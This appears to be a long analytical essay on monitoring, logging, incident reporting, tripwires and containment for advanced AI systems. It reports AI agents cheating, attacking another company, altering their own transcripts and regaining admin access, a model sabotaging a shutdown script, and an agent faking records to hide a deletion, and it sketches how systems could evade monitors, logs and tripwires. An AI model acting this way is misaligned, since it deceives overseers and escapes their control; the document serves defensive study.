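Deterrence removes little risk if it mainly affects systems the monitor would probably have caught anyway. Suppose there is a 5% yearly chance that a system will start trying to cause a catastrophe and keep trying until it succeeds or is caught. Half of that chance comes from systems the monitor catches on 20% of attempts, and half from systems it catches on only 0.1%. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If nothing deters either kind, the yearly risk of catastrophe is about 2.4%. If the monitor completely deters the first kind, it halves the chance that a system starts trying, but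 the risk only falls to about 2.3%, because the monitor would have caught most of the deterred systems before they succeeded.

Deterrence can still reduce expected harm, but it can't support a bounded-harm guarantee, because that guarantee has to hold even if the system tries.

### Keeping a capable system uncertain

Random checks deter a system only if they are frequent enough. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system needs only five bad actions to escape and overseers check one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is 99.5%. To have a 20% chance of checking at least one, they would need to check about 4.4% of all actions.

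The system may also understand its oversight better than its developer thinks. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises this possibility. It also says a misaligned model might deliberately do badly in tests to reduce the monitoring it faces. If that worked, the model would lower c before attempting anything.

Developers can add uncertainty with decoys, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Suppose half of a system's apparent opportunities are decoys, and overseers notice every attempt on one. Suppose also that an attempt on a real opportunity has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of being caught. If the system can't tell which opportunities are real, the gain from succeeding has to be more than 120 times the loss from being caught for an attempt to be worthwhile. If it can tell, the gain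 only has to be more than 20 times the loss.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Counting such remarks understates how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without saying so, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. The same paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when given a staged opportunity.

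That result gives some hope for deterrence. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a model that can never rule out a test might behave well in real situations too.

Suspecting a test can also make a model less careful. In several of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, and it broke into real organisations' systems. A system that believes it is being tested has a reason to behave only if it thinks misbehaving in the test would have bad consequences for it.

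### Better behaviour or better hiding

Evidence is mixed on how models behave when they believe people are watching. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research on a closely related belief, that they are being tested. Models that say they are being tested often behave more safely, but the effects of experiments that change this belief have varied in size and direction. One study of open-weight models found at most small effects on their answers.

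Simply telling a model that people are watching may have very little effect. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models hints and checked whether the models mentioned them in their reasoning. They did so 20.7% of the time normally and 21.8% of the time when told that somebody was observing their reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the experiment tested openness, and the models had no obvious reason to fear being caught.

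An AI system's behavior may depend on who is observing it. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had GPT-5.2 agents debate whether AI is conscious. The agents' vocabulary became about 25% more varied over a debate when they were told that university researchers were evaluating them, 22% when the evaluator was an AI system, and 18% when the researchers were only the intended audience. These changes in style are weak evidence about whether a monitor would prevent sabotage.

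Studies of models with something to hide are more relevant. In *Opening the Box Changes the Cat*, Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha (2026) found that models with a harmful secret task rarely expressed a firm suspicion that they were being monitored. Some reacted by abandoning the task and others by trying to conceal it.

In the July incident at OpenAI, which was not a planned experiment, the agents believed a scorer would check their methods, but this didn't deter them from cheating. That belief was the main reason many of them attacked Hugging Face, and some altered their own transcripts. Their goal was to pass the task, so the prospect of a check was another obstacle to overcome.

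A developer can't easily tell from a monitor's alerts whether monitoring has deterred a system or led it to hide its violations better. Suppose a monitor catches half of 200 minor violations in one month, giving 100 real alerts. The developer then tells its agents about the monitor, and the next month it gets 40. If the monitor still caught half, violations fell to 80 and 40 went unnoticed. But if the agents got better at hiding and the monitor caught only a fifth, there were still 200 violations, and 160 went unnoticed.

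Thoroughly investigating a random sample of the work that raised no alert could distinguish the two cases, if the investigators can see what the monitor missed. This is practical for common violations such as cheating on tests. But if only one task in 100,000 contains an attempt at sabotage, a sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of including such an attempt.

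## What logs are worth after prevention has failed

An act of sabotage that no monitor flagged may still be in the incident log, where somebody can find it months later. The log may have deterred the system from doing worse. Otherwise, it lowers expected harm only if people use it to discover the sabotage, identify the system responsible, remove whatever that system left behind and prevent a repeat.

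### From discovery to repair

Discovering harm by an AI system requires timestamped records from every machine the system could reach, including those it was never meant to use, and enough records of ordinary work to show what is unusual. Without these records, harm can continue unnoticed. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had broken into a real system in January. The company could discover this only because it still had the transcript.

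Attribution requires records that tie each action to one run of one model. Many of OpenAI's research runs used the same login for the shared service that became the agents' message board, so the login alone couldn't identify which agent had acted. OpenAI stopped giving that login to new runs in July. When an incident involves two companies, they also need records they can compare. OpenAI and Hugging Face, investigating separately, both found the same storage account on a third company's service.

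Without good logs, a government might blame the wrong party for an attack and retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times by the research organisation RAND, in which participants played senior security advisers to the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought China, terrorists or an AI agent was responsible.

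To clean up, responders need to know every account the system created, every password it read, every setting it changed and every copy it made. Missing even one can let agents back in. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. If its records had revealed each account with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 22 would have been 32%. Responders who don't trust their list to be complete have to rebuild the affected systems, as OpenAI did with a whole computing cluster, its database and its storage.

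To prevent a repeat, developers need records of why the system acted as it did, including training records. OpenAI's records showed that in at least one case, training had rewarded the model for probing infrastructure it wasn't supposed to touch, and that such probing became more common over one of its training runs. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up only 22% of the test but about 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks might have helped more than fixing another sandbox vulnerability.

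METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It also wants them to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By that standard, a developer that deletes an experimental model after an incident destroys part of the evidence. Keeping the model is also risky, because somebody might steal it or run it again. OpenAI moved its copies to restricted storage.

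### What makes a log hard to defeat

A capable system may be able to read or alter its own log, or act where nothing records it. The log must therefore be as complete as possible before anything goes wrong. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission reasons that signs of a coming incident are often scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. Gaps also limit what investigators can conclude. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no large data transfer in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left.

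Two separately collected records allow a rough check for gaps. Suppose the agent's computer records 60 forbidden actions, the network records 80, and 48 actions appear in both records. The computer's record therefore includes 60% of the actions in the network's record. If it also includes 60% of all forbidden actions, there were about 100 in total. The two records together contain 92, so about eight are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, but an AI system could learn how the records are made and hide actions from both. If it had hidden another 50 actions this way, the estimate would still be 100.

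Each log entry should go straight to storage that accepts additions but no changes, under credentials the AI system cannot obtain. The agents in July read the credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and a separate tool offers little protection if the AI system can obtain its keys. Backups need the same safeguards, because keeping three copies adds little protection if one administrator account can delete them all.

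Developers also need to keep logs long enough to trace an incident back to its start. An OpenAI agent first left a file on the shared service on 8 May, 73 days before the company linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept its logs for only 60 days, it would already have deleted the record of that first file.

Finally, somebody has to read the logs. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI models to investigate roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on experiments. At that rate, examining the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would cost over $140 billion. This estimate is too high because the July transcripts were unusually long, but it shows why broad searches have to be much shallower than an investigation of one incident.

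Cheaper or faster tools for reading logs help only if investigators can trust them. The rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the models that Wijk's team used, and Wijk called the models' analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Simple programs that count or match entries can't be swayed. For questions that require judgement, investigators can use a model unrelated to the suspect and check a random sample of its answers by hand. They should choose and test these tools before an emergency, since Hugging Face discovered during one that commercial models would refuse the work.

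### How a hash chain reveals changes

Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that later changes leave a trace. They use a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. With a good one, changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on both that entry and the previous entry's code.

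Suppose a log lists the number of each file an agent opens and gives each entry a code. The code is calculated by multiplying the previous entry's code by 31, adding the file number and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code. The agent opens files 12, 40 and 7, then changes the second entry to hide that it opened file 40.

| Entry | Original file number | Original code | Altered file number | Recalculated code |
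|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 412 | 41 | 413 |
| 3 | 7 | 779 | 7 | 810 |

An auditor who wrote down the final code, 779, before the change will get 810 when recalculating it, and will know that somebody has altered the log. Deleting an entry would also change the result. (This toy calculation is easy to fool, because many other lists also end in 779. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes.)

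The auditor's copy of the code has to be somewhere the agent can't write. Otherwise the agent could recalculate every code in the log and replace the auditor's copy too. The auditor also has to copy the code often. If the auditor copies it once an hour, the agent can rewrite up to an hour of entries without leaving a trace.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the agent had opened file 40 by a route that the log didn't cover, the log would contain only files 12 and 7. The auditor would write down a final code of 379, and every later check would succeed. If the agent had made the log record file 41 from the start, the auditor would write down 810, and later checks would also succeed. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found in OpenAI's transcripts were false from the moment of recording, so a hash chain would not have exposed them. Finding such entries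 requires a second record that the agent doesn't control, such as one kept by the computer that holds the files.

### Learning from crashes

Commercial aviation probably has the best system for learning from recorded failures. Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and altitude, and both can survive most crashes. Under international rules, independent investigators study accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. They normally publish their findings, so an airline can fix a fault that has caused accidents only at other airlines.

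Missing records have also hampered aviation investigations. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, automatic messages from the aircraft showed within days that its speed readings had been inconsistent. But investigators couldn't explain how the crew lost control until they recovered the recorders from the seabed almost two years later. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. Its voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours and continued running after the landing, so it recorded over the blowout before anyone saved the audio. The US Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours.

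Near misses also provide lessons. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots are more willing to use it because NASA doesn't regulate them, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

AI has no regular equivalent, although METR has made a start. Its *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, but METR depended on those companies for access. From 2027, California will publish an anonymized yearly summary that combines the serious incidents developers report to it, so an engineer at another company may learn how many there were but not how to prevent one.

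Aviation can learn from accidents because even the worst crash leaves other aircraft flying and people able to investigate. Airlines also fly the same types of aircraft for decades, whereas an AI company may replace a model before anyone has finished investigating it.

A crash is much harder to investigate when a person may have tried to mislead investigators than when a component has failed, as the case of SilkAir Flight 185 shows. The aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 1997, killing all 104 people on board, and both flight recorders had stopped before the final dive. American investigators thought the captain had probably crashed it deliberately, but the official Indonesian report reached no conclusion about the cause. If AI systems learn to interfere with their own records, disputes like this could become common.

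### Reporting duties begin with discovery

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require AI developers to report incidents. The reporting deadlines generally start only when the developer discovers the incident.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice covers the few companies with the most advanced general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply with the EU's AI Act in another way, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Under the code, a company must report within two days if its model causes, or is reasonably suspected of causing, serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property,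 the environment or fundamental rights, according to ALLAI (2025).

The 15-day period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If a five-day limit had applied in the same way to the attack on Hugging Face, the five days would have started on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The code also requires companies to look beyond their own monitors for incidents, in news reports, research and public databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). After the first report, companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

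California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident". If they discover that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
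- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways. Deaths and billion-dollar losses are hard to miss, though a developer may not realise that its model caused them. The item about deception is more demanding because it covers the incidents a developer is least likely to discover. If a model succeeds in deceiving its monitors, the developer won't know there is anything to report.

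New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter limit of 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), which describes the act before its final amendment. This assumes the developer can notice an event and recognise what it is. A slow or reluctant investigation could delay the deadline. The final amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

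These deadlines matter less than the time it takes to discover an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. Even if the law had required a report, a 72-hour deadline would have made it due only 12 days earlier than a 15-day deadline.

The laws also differ in what a report must contain. The EU's code requires the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which could help other companies. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. Regulators could use a report with these four items to open an inquiry, but engineers would learn little from it about how to prevent a repeat.

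According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the July attack by 700 agents on another company "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the same office said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That aim is reasonable, since too many minor reports could bury the important ones. But a threshold that excludes the July attack also excludes many of the incidents that regulators would want to learn from before one causes deaths.

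In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

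OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would make it harder for developers to avoid the duty to report incidents by not knowing about them, though the monitors would still miss some.

### When the first serious failure is irreversible

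Suppose a company that learned nothing from its mistakes would have n serious failures, and each has a probability q of being irreversible, independently of the others. The chance of at least one irreversible failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With ten failures and q at 10%, the chance is 65%. If the company had perfect logs and used them to prevent every failure after the first, the chance would fall to 10%, a large benefit from a measure that prevents nothing by itself. With q at 90%, doing the same would lower the chance only from nearly 100% to 90%.

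Learning from serious failures cannot reduce the risk below q, because the first one happens before anyone can learn from it. Smaller incidents can help if they happen earlier and reveal the same weakness. Stix and colleagues define strict loss of control as permanent, so in that case q is 100% and learning from the event itself cannot reduce the risk.

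## Tripwires and the time left to respond

If an AI system's first serious failure could be irreversible, something has to stop the system before the harm becomes permanent. Developers can prepare for this with a tripwire, which can mean either a detector that shuts a system down as soon as it is triggered or an organisation's promise to act once its models reach a certain capability.

### A detector and a promise

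In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described tripwires, mechanisms that test an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down at the first sign of danger. A chapter summary from the IEET, a technology ethics institute, lists three types. One detects attempts to break out of confinement, another detects abilities that are growing unusually fast or nearing a dangerous level, and the third watches the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a change in its goals. One of Bostrom's examples is a fake network socket that seems to lead to the internet but triggers a shutdown.

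Bostrom thought tripwires were an important addition to other safeguards during a system's development. He doubted that they could restrain a full superintelligence, because people could hardly be sure it wouldn't find a way around anything they designed. He also warned that a tripwire is useless if impatient developers switch the system back on, or change it just enough to avoid triggering the tripwire again. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading group notes on Bostrom's book, adds that tripwires only stall a dangerous system. Its developer still has no safe way to use it fully, and someone less careful may build another.

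Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, described the promise. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays if they aren't. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious amateur through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The amateur might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, and the chance of success might be more than 10%. A developer whose model could do this could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such help. It could store the model only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights. (Karnofsky discloses in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he has since joined the company.)

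Such promises spread quickly. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. At least one tripwire has gone off. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line between low and high risk.

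Anthropic could manage those protections. The next levels might have required it to pause for years, and it dropped its commitment to pause before reaching them. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the required response would have been so burdensome. They would rather have an honest change than a promise the company wouldn't keep. That is fair, but it means Anthropic kept the promise while the response was manageable and dropped it for the most dangerous models, which required more burdensome responses.

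A company can also change its own tripwires. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February and May 2026. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but it also lets the company move a threshold as a model gets close to it.

### What a tripwire consists of

A tripwire has four parts, and it fails if any one of them does.

| Part | Example for a coding agent | How it can fail |
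|---|---|---|
| Signal | A record of every outside server the agent contacts | The agent uses a connection that nobody records |
| Threshold | One contact with a server that isn't on an approved list | Staff loosen the rule after too many false alarms |
| Authority to act | The engineer on duty may stop any run without asking | The engineer has to ask a manager who wants the run to finish |
| Action | Cut the agent's network connection and cancel its credentials | Other copies of the agent keep running |

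The main weakness of Karnofsky's commitments is that the company decides whether its own model has crossed the line, even though it would bear the burden of responding. He recognized this problem in 2024, when he wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low and that he wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation. But he also suggested that early commitments could contain escape clauses that would free a company if a competitor without such commitments was close to building more capable models.

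The action a tripwire triggers can fail because the agent doesn't cooperate. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials to continue its task. Sabotage was rarer when the instructions said more clearly that shutdown took priority, but some models still did it.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) introduces a test for an even more demanding kind of stop, in which somebody else controls the agent. The researchers place text for a malicious web-browsing agent to read, and the agent has to halt before it completes its harmful task. This can fail because the text never reaches the agent or because the agent ignores it. The text can also stop harmless agents that read it. The researchers present their four versions of the text as a starting point for research, not as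 defences ready for use. A developer stopping its own agent would do better to cut off the agent's power or network from a machine the agent can't reach.

### Hours against minutes

Even a tripwire with four sound parts can be too slow. It prevents irreversible harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

where every time runs from the start of the harmful attempt.

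Suppose an agent starts copying a model's weights to an outside server. The file is one terabyte and the connection carries 500 megabytes a second, so the copy takes 33 minutes. A monitor raises an alert after two minutes. The engineer on duty opens it an hour later, spends another hour deciding, and needs five minutes to cut the connection. By then, two hours and seven minutes have passed since the copying began, and the full copy has been on the outside server for over an hour and a half. An automatic stop that cuts the connection five seconds after the alert would limit the loss to about 6% of the file.

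The developer can also slow the agent down. Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave its network, partly to protect its weights. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, the results in the example change completely:

| | No speed limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to copy the whole file | 33 minutes | 28 hours |
| Share copied before the engineer stops it | 100% | 8% |
| Share copied before an automatic stop | 6% | 0.1% |

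Human review is often slower than it looks. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' work within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction. If an agent did something harmful ten minutes into a two-hour session, the alert could come two hours and 20 minutes after the act. OpenAI said that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. Its newer rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false. That would also narrowly miss the deadline in the earlier example, because two, 30 and five minutes add up to 37.

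Response times also vary over the week. If staff decide within 15 minutes during a 40-hour working week but take five hours at other times, they can meet the 33-minute deadline during only 24% of the week. An agent with access to a clock could choose to act outside working hours, when staff would respond too late.

An automatic stop works at any hour, but it also interrupts harmless work. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 agent tasks a month and the tripwire wrongly stops 0.5% of them, at £200 each, so false alarms cost £10,000 a month. Suppose also that the chance of a real attempt to steal the weights is 0.1% each month, and that the automatic stop raises the chance of preventing it from 24% to 90%. The stop is then worth £660,000 a month if a theft would do £1 billion of damage, but only £6,600, less than the false alarms cost, if it would do £10 million. Automatic stops therefore make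 most sense for rare, very expensive harm that nobody can undo, and people can respond to other alerts.

Stopping an agent can be dangerous if it runs something people depend on, such as part of a hospital's network. In that case the tripwire might withdraw only the agent's riskiest permissions. The developer can also have the tripwire pause the agent automatically and let people decide whether to restart it, so that the hours they spend deciding don't count against the deadline.

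The timing condition also applies to if-then commitments, but there the delays last months. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, but these tests are too easy for a pass to show that the risk is high. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper recommends adding "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that developers could run in principle. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

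Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the response starts when a model comes near the dangerous capability. The buffer may have to be very large. If testing takes three months, building the safeguards takes nine, and capability on some measure doubles every four months, a company has to act when its models are at one-eighth of the dangerous level. Many people will reasonably say that the models are harmless at that point.

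### Warning levels

Governments face the same choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels, is meant to help them decide when to act. It uses seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

| Level | What people have observed |
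|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

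The most important step is from level 3 to level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the scale's creators, explains that people can still reverse the situation at level 3, but that this ability may start to break down at level 4.

The scale is hard to apply to actual cases, and two officials using it in good faith could reach very different conclusions. The coding agent that wiped a production database in 2025 also invented over 4,000 user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. As an isolated incident, this belongs at level 2. But the institute sees deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming in this kind of conduct, and there was also concealment and measurable harm, which are signs of level 4. People contained the damage quickly, however, so the reversibility test would put it below level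 4.

The levels provide only a signal and a threshold. The institute doesn't say who must do what at level 3, though it plans to publish ways of reducing the risk. It takes no position on the current level. It warns that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and may act too fast for people to contain them.

In a July 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation across the industry's safety frameworks. They recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. California's and New York's reporting laws don't specify when to shut a system down.

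### Why people explain alerts away

Without a response set in advance, somebody has to interpret each alert, and the innocent explanation is usually more likely. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, another creator of the warning scale, says in the *Q&A* that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in deployed systems as "glitches".

Stopping a run can be right even when the alert is probably false. If an alert has a 2% chance of being real, ignoring a real one would cost £50 million and stopping the run costs £100,000, the expected loss from carrying on is £1 million, ten times the cost of stopping. But the engineer who stops the run will look foolish 98% of the time, and colleagues will notice the delay immediately. A rule written in advance lets the company do this calculation before anyone knows whose project will be delayed, and it protects the engineer who follows it.

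People also explain alerts away one at a time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent is doing something dangerous, and each alert is five times as likely if it is than if it isn't. One alert raises the chance to about 5%, which may seem low enough to carry on. Three independent alerts raise it to 56%. Staff who judge each alert from scratch, or who never hear about the others, as happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026, will estimate a 5% chance each time. A simple rule can prevent this, such as stopping after the second unexplained alert within a month.

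*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done so and development has continued, so the post argues that companies should now act as if they had made that commitment. However, its author chose the conditions after seeing models meet them. None of those early signs led to a catastrophe, so the hypothetical threshold may have been too low. But if people decide that each threshold was too low after models cross it, no warning sign will lead to a pause.

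Karnofsky has become more sceptical of rigid promises. In his 2026 post he argues that they can bind a company to measures that do little for safety, and that its staff may then follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose. This objection is strong against a commitment about models that won't exist for two years, but much weaker against a rule that pauses a suspicious run today, because the company knows the system involved and a mistaken pause does little harm.

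### Systems that avoid the wire

A capable system may avoid a tripwire it has learned about. It could stay away from the fake network socket, keep its activity below the threshold or deliberately do badly on a capability test. A system with the goal of continuing to run also has a reason to disable the tripwire. By the time a test reveals a dangerous level of ability, the system may already be able to prevent its shutdown.

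Tripwires can still catch systems that are careless or not yet very capable, and such systems may come first. Suppose three successive generations of a misaligned model have a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of avoiding the developer's tripwires. If each generation makes one attempt, the chance that at least one sets off a tripwire is 98%. The developer would almost certainly get a warning before a fourth generation that could avoid the tripwires 95% of the time.

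The chance of a warning depends on whether the weaker models make an attempt. If each generation has only a 10% chance of making one, the chance of a warning falls to 19%. It also falls if models go from clumsy to skilful in a single training run, with no generation in between. And if developers respond to each alarm by training away the behaviour that set it off, they may end up with a model that has the same aims and has learned to avoid the tripwires.

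Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes removing a system's motive to avoid tripwires by making shutdown its final goal. Barriers keep the system from its off switch until it has finished useful work for people. If it becomes capable enough to get past the barriers, it presses the switch, so its goal acts as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. Goldstein argues that shutdown is easier to define than most alternative goals. But developers would still have to make sure that the system had learned that goal, and a system that couldn't reach the switch might threaten people to make them press it.

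Ordinary tripwires can catch weaker systems, but they stop working once a system can recognise them or guess where they are, and is patient enough to wait. Some may work for longer because they are on machines the system can't see or change.

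## Containment that leaks and action after an escape

A capable AI system may eventually get past any barrier its developer can build. Until then, the barrier can slow the system down, limit what it can reach and how many copies of it run, and force it to act in ways that are easier to notice.

### What a leaky barrier can do

| Barrier | Delays the system | Reduces its reach | Makes it more noticeable | Limits copies |
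|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A little | Yes | Yes, when it seeks more access | No |
| Network segmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the crossing points | A little |
| Short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes, once they expire | Yes, when it replaces them | No |
| Limits on computing power | Yes, if the work is easy to share | No | A little | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, through large transfers | Yes, outside the company |

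Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that fixes a website's layout doesn't need the customer database, so without further access the worst it can do is ruin the layout. To get more access, it has to request it or steal it, and a log can record both.

Network segmentation divides a network into parts with few connections between them, so staff can watch those connections more closely than they could watch the whole network. This works only if the parts are actually separate. In July, OpenAI's agents got around their segmentation through a service they all shared.

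Credentials that expire quickly are less useful to steal. Suppose an agent steals keys at random points in their lifetimes and first tries to use them six hours later. If each key lasts 90 days, 99.7% of them still work. If each lasts eight hours, only 25% do, and the agent has to risk detection again to replace the others. This protection fails if the agent can reach the service that issues the keys.

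Limits on computing power restrict how many copies can work at once. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each had done an hour of work and OpenAI had allowed only eight to run at a time, the same work would have taken more than three and a half days, while Hugging Face shut the agents out in a little over two days.

Limits on outgoing traffic slow the theft of model weights, as in the earlier example of a one-terabyte file. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, an unusually large transfer is also easy to spot, so security systems can block it. The company hopes to make the limits so strict that a thief who had already compromised much of its network would still struggle to steal the weights unnoticed. It also requires two people to authorise certain actions. Anthropic designed these measures against human thieves, but the traffic limits delay an AI system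 just as much. They do little to protect small secrets such as passwords.

### How delay can rescue a late detection

Suppose a security team checks an agent's activity every morning at nine and needs two hours to shut it down. At ten one morning, the agent sets out to find and publish a hospital's patient records. On an open network this takes nine hours, so the records are public by seven in the evening, 14 hours before the team's next check.

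Now suppose the hospital divides its network into five parts, and the agent needs five hours to break through each of the four boundaries. The job would take 29 hours instead of nine, ending at three o'clock the next afternoon. The team notices at nine that morning and shuts the agent down at eleven, four hours before it would have finished. The shutdown comes in time even though every boundary the agent reached may have failed and the monitoring hasn't improved.

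The agent can't avoid this by choosing a better time to start. The best time is just after a morning check, but that leaves only 26 hours before the shutdown, and the agent needs 29. With three boundaries it would need only 24 hours and could succeed. One extra barrier can therefore be enough to stop it, provided that the team recognises what it sees.

But an agent that worked ten times faster would finish in under three hours. Barriers that take skill to break become less useful as AI systems become more skilful, but a limit on how fast a cable carries data doesn't depend on their skill.

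In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND want to base more security on limits that intelligence alone can't overcome. Their example is a secret message between two people that a superintelligent AI tries to read. As the AI becomes more capable, the defenders add protections, ending with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally consistent with the coded text, so the AI can't work out the right one. It has to steal the key or get it from a person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't promise perfect security, but they think such safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" harmful actions.

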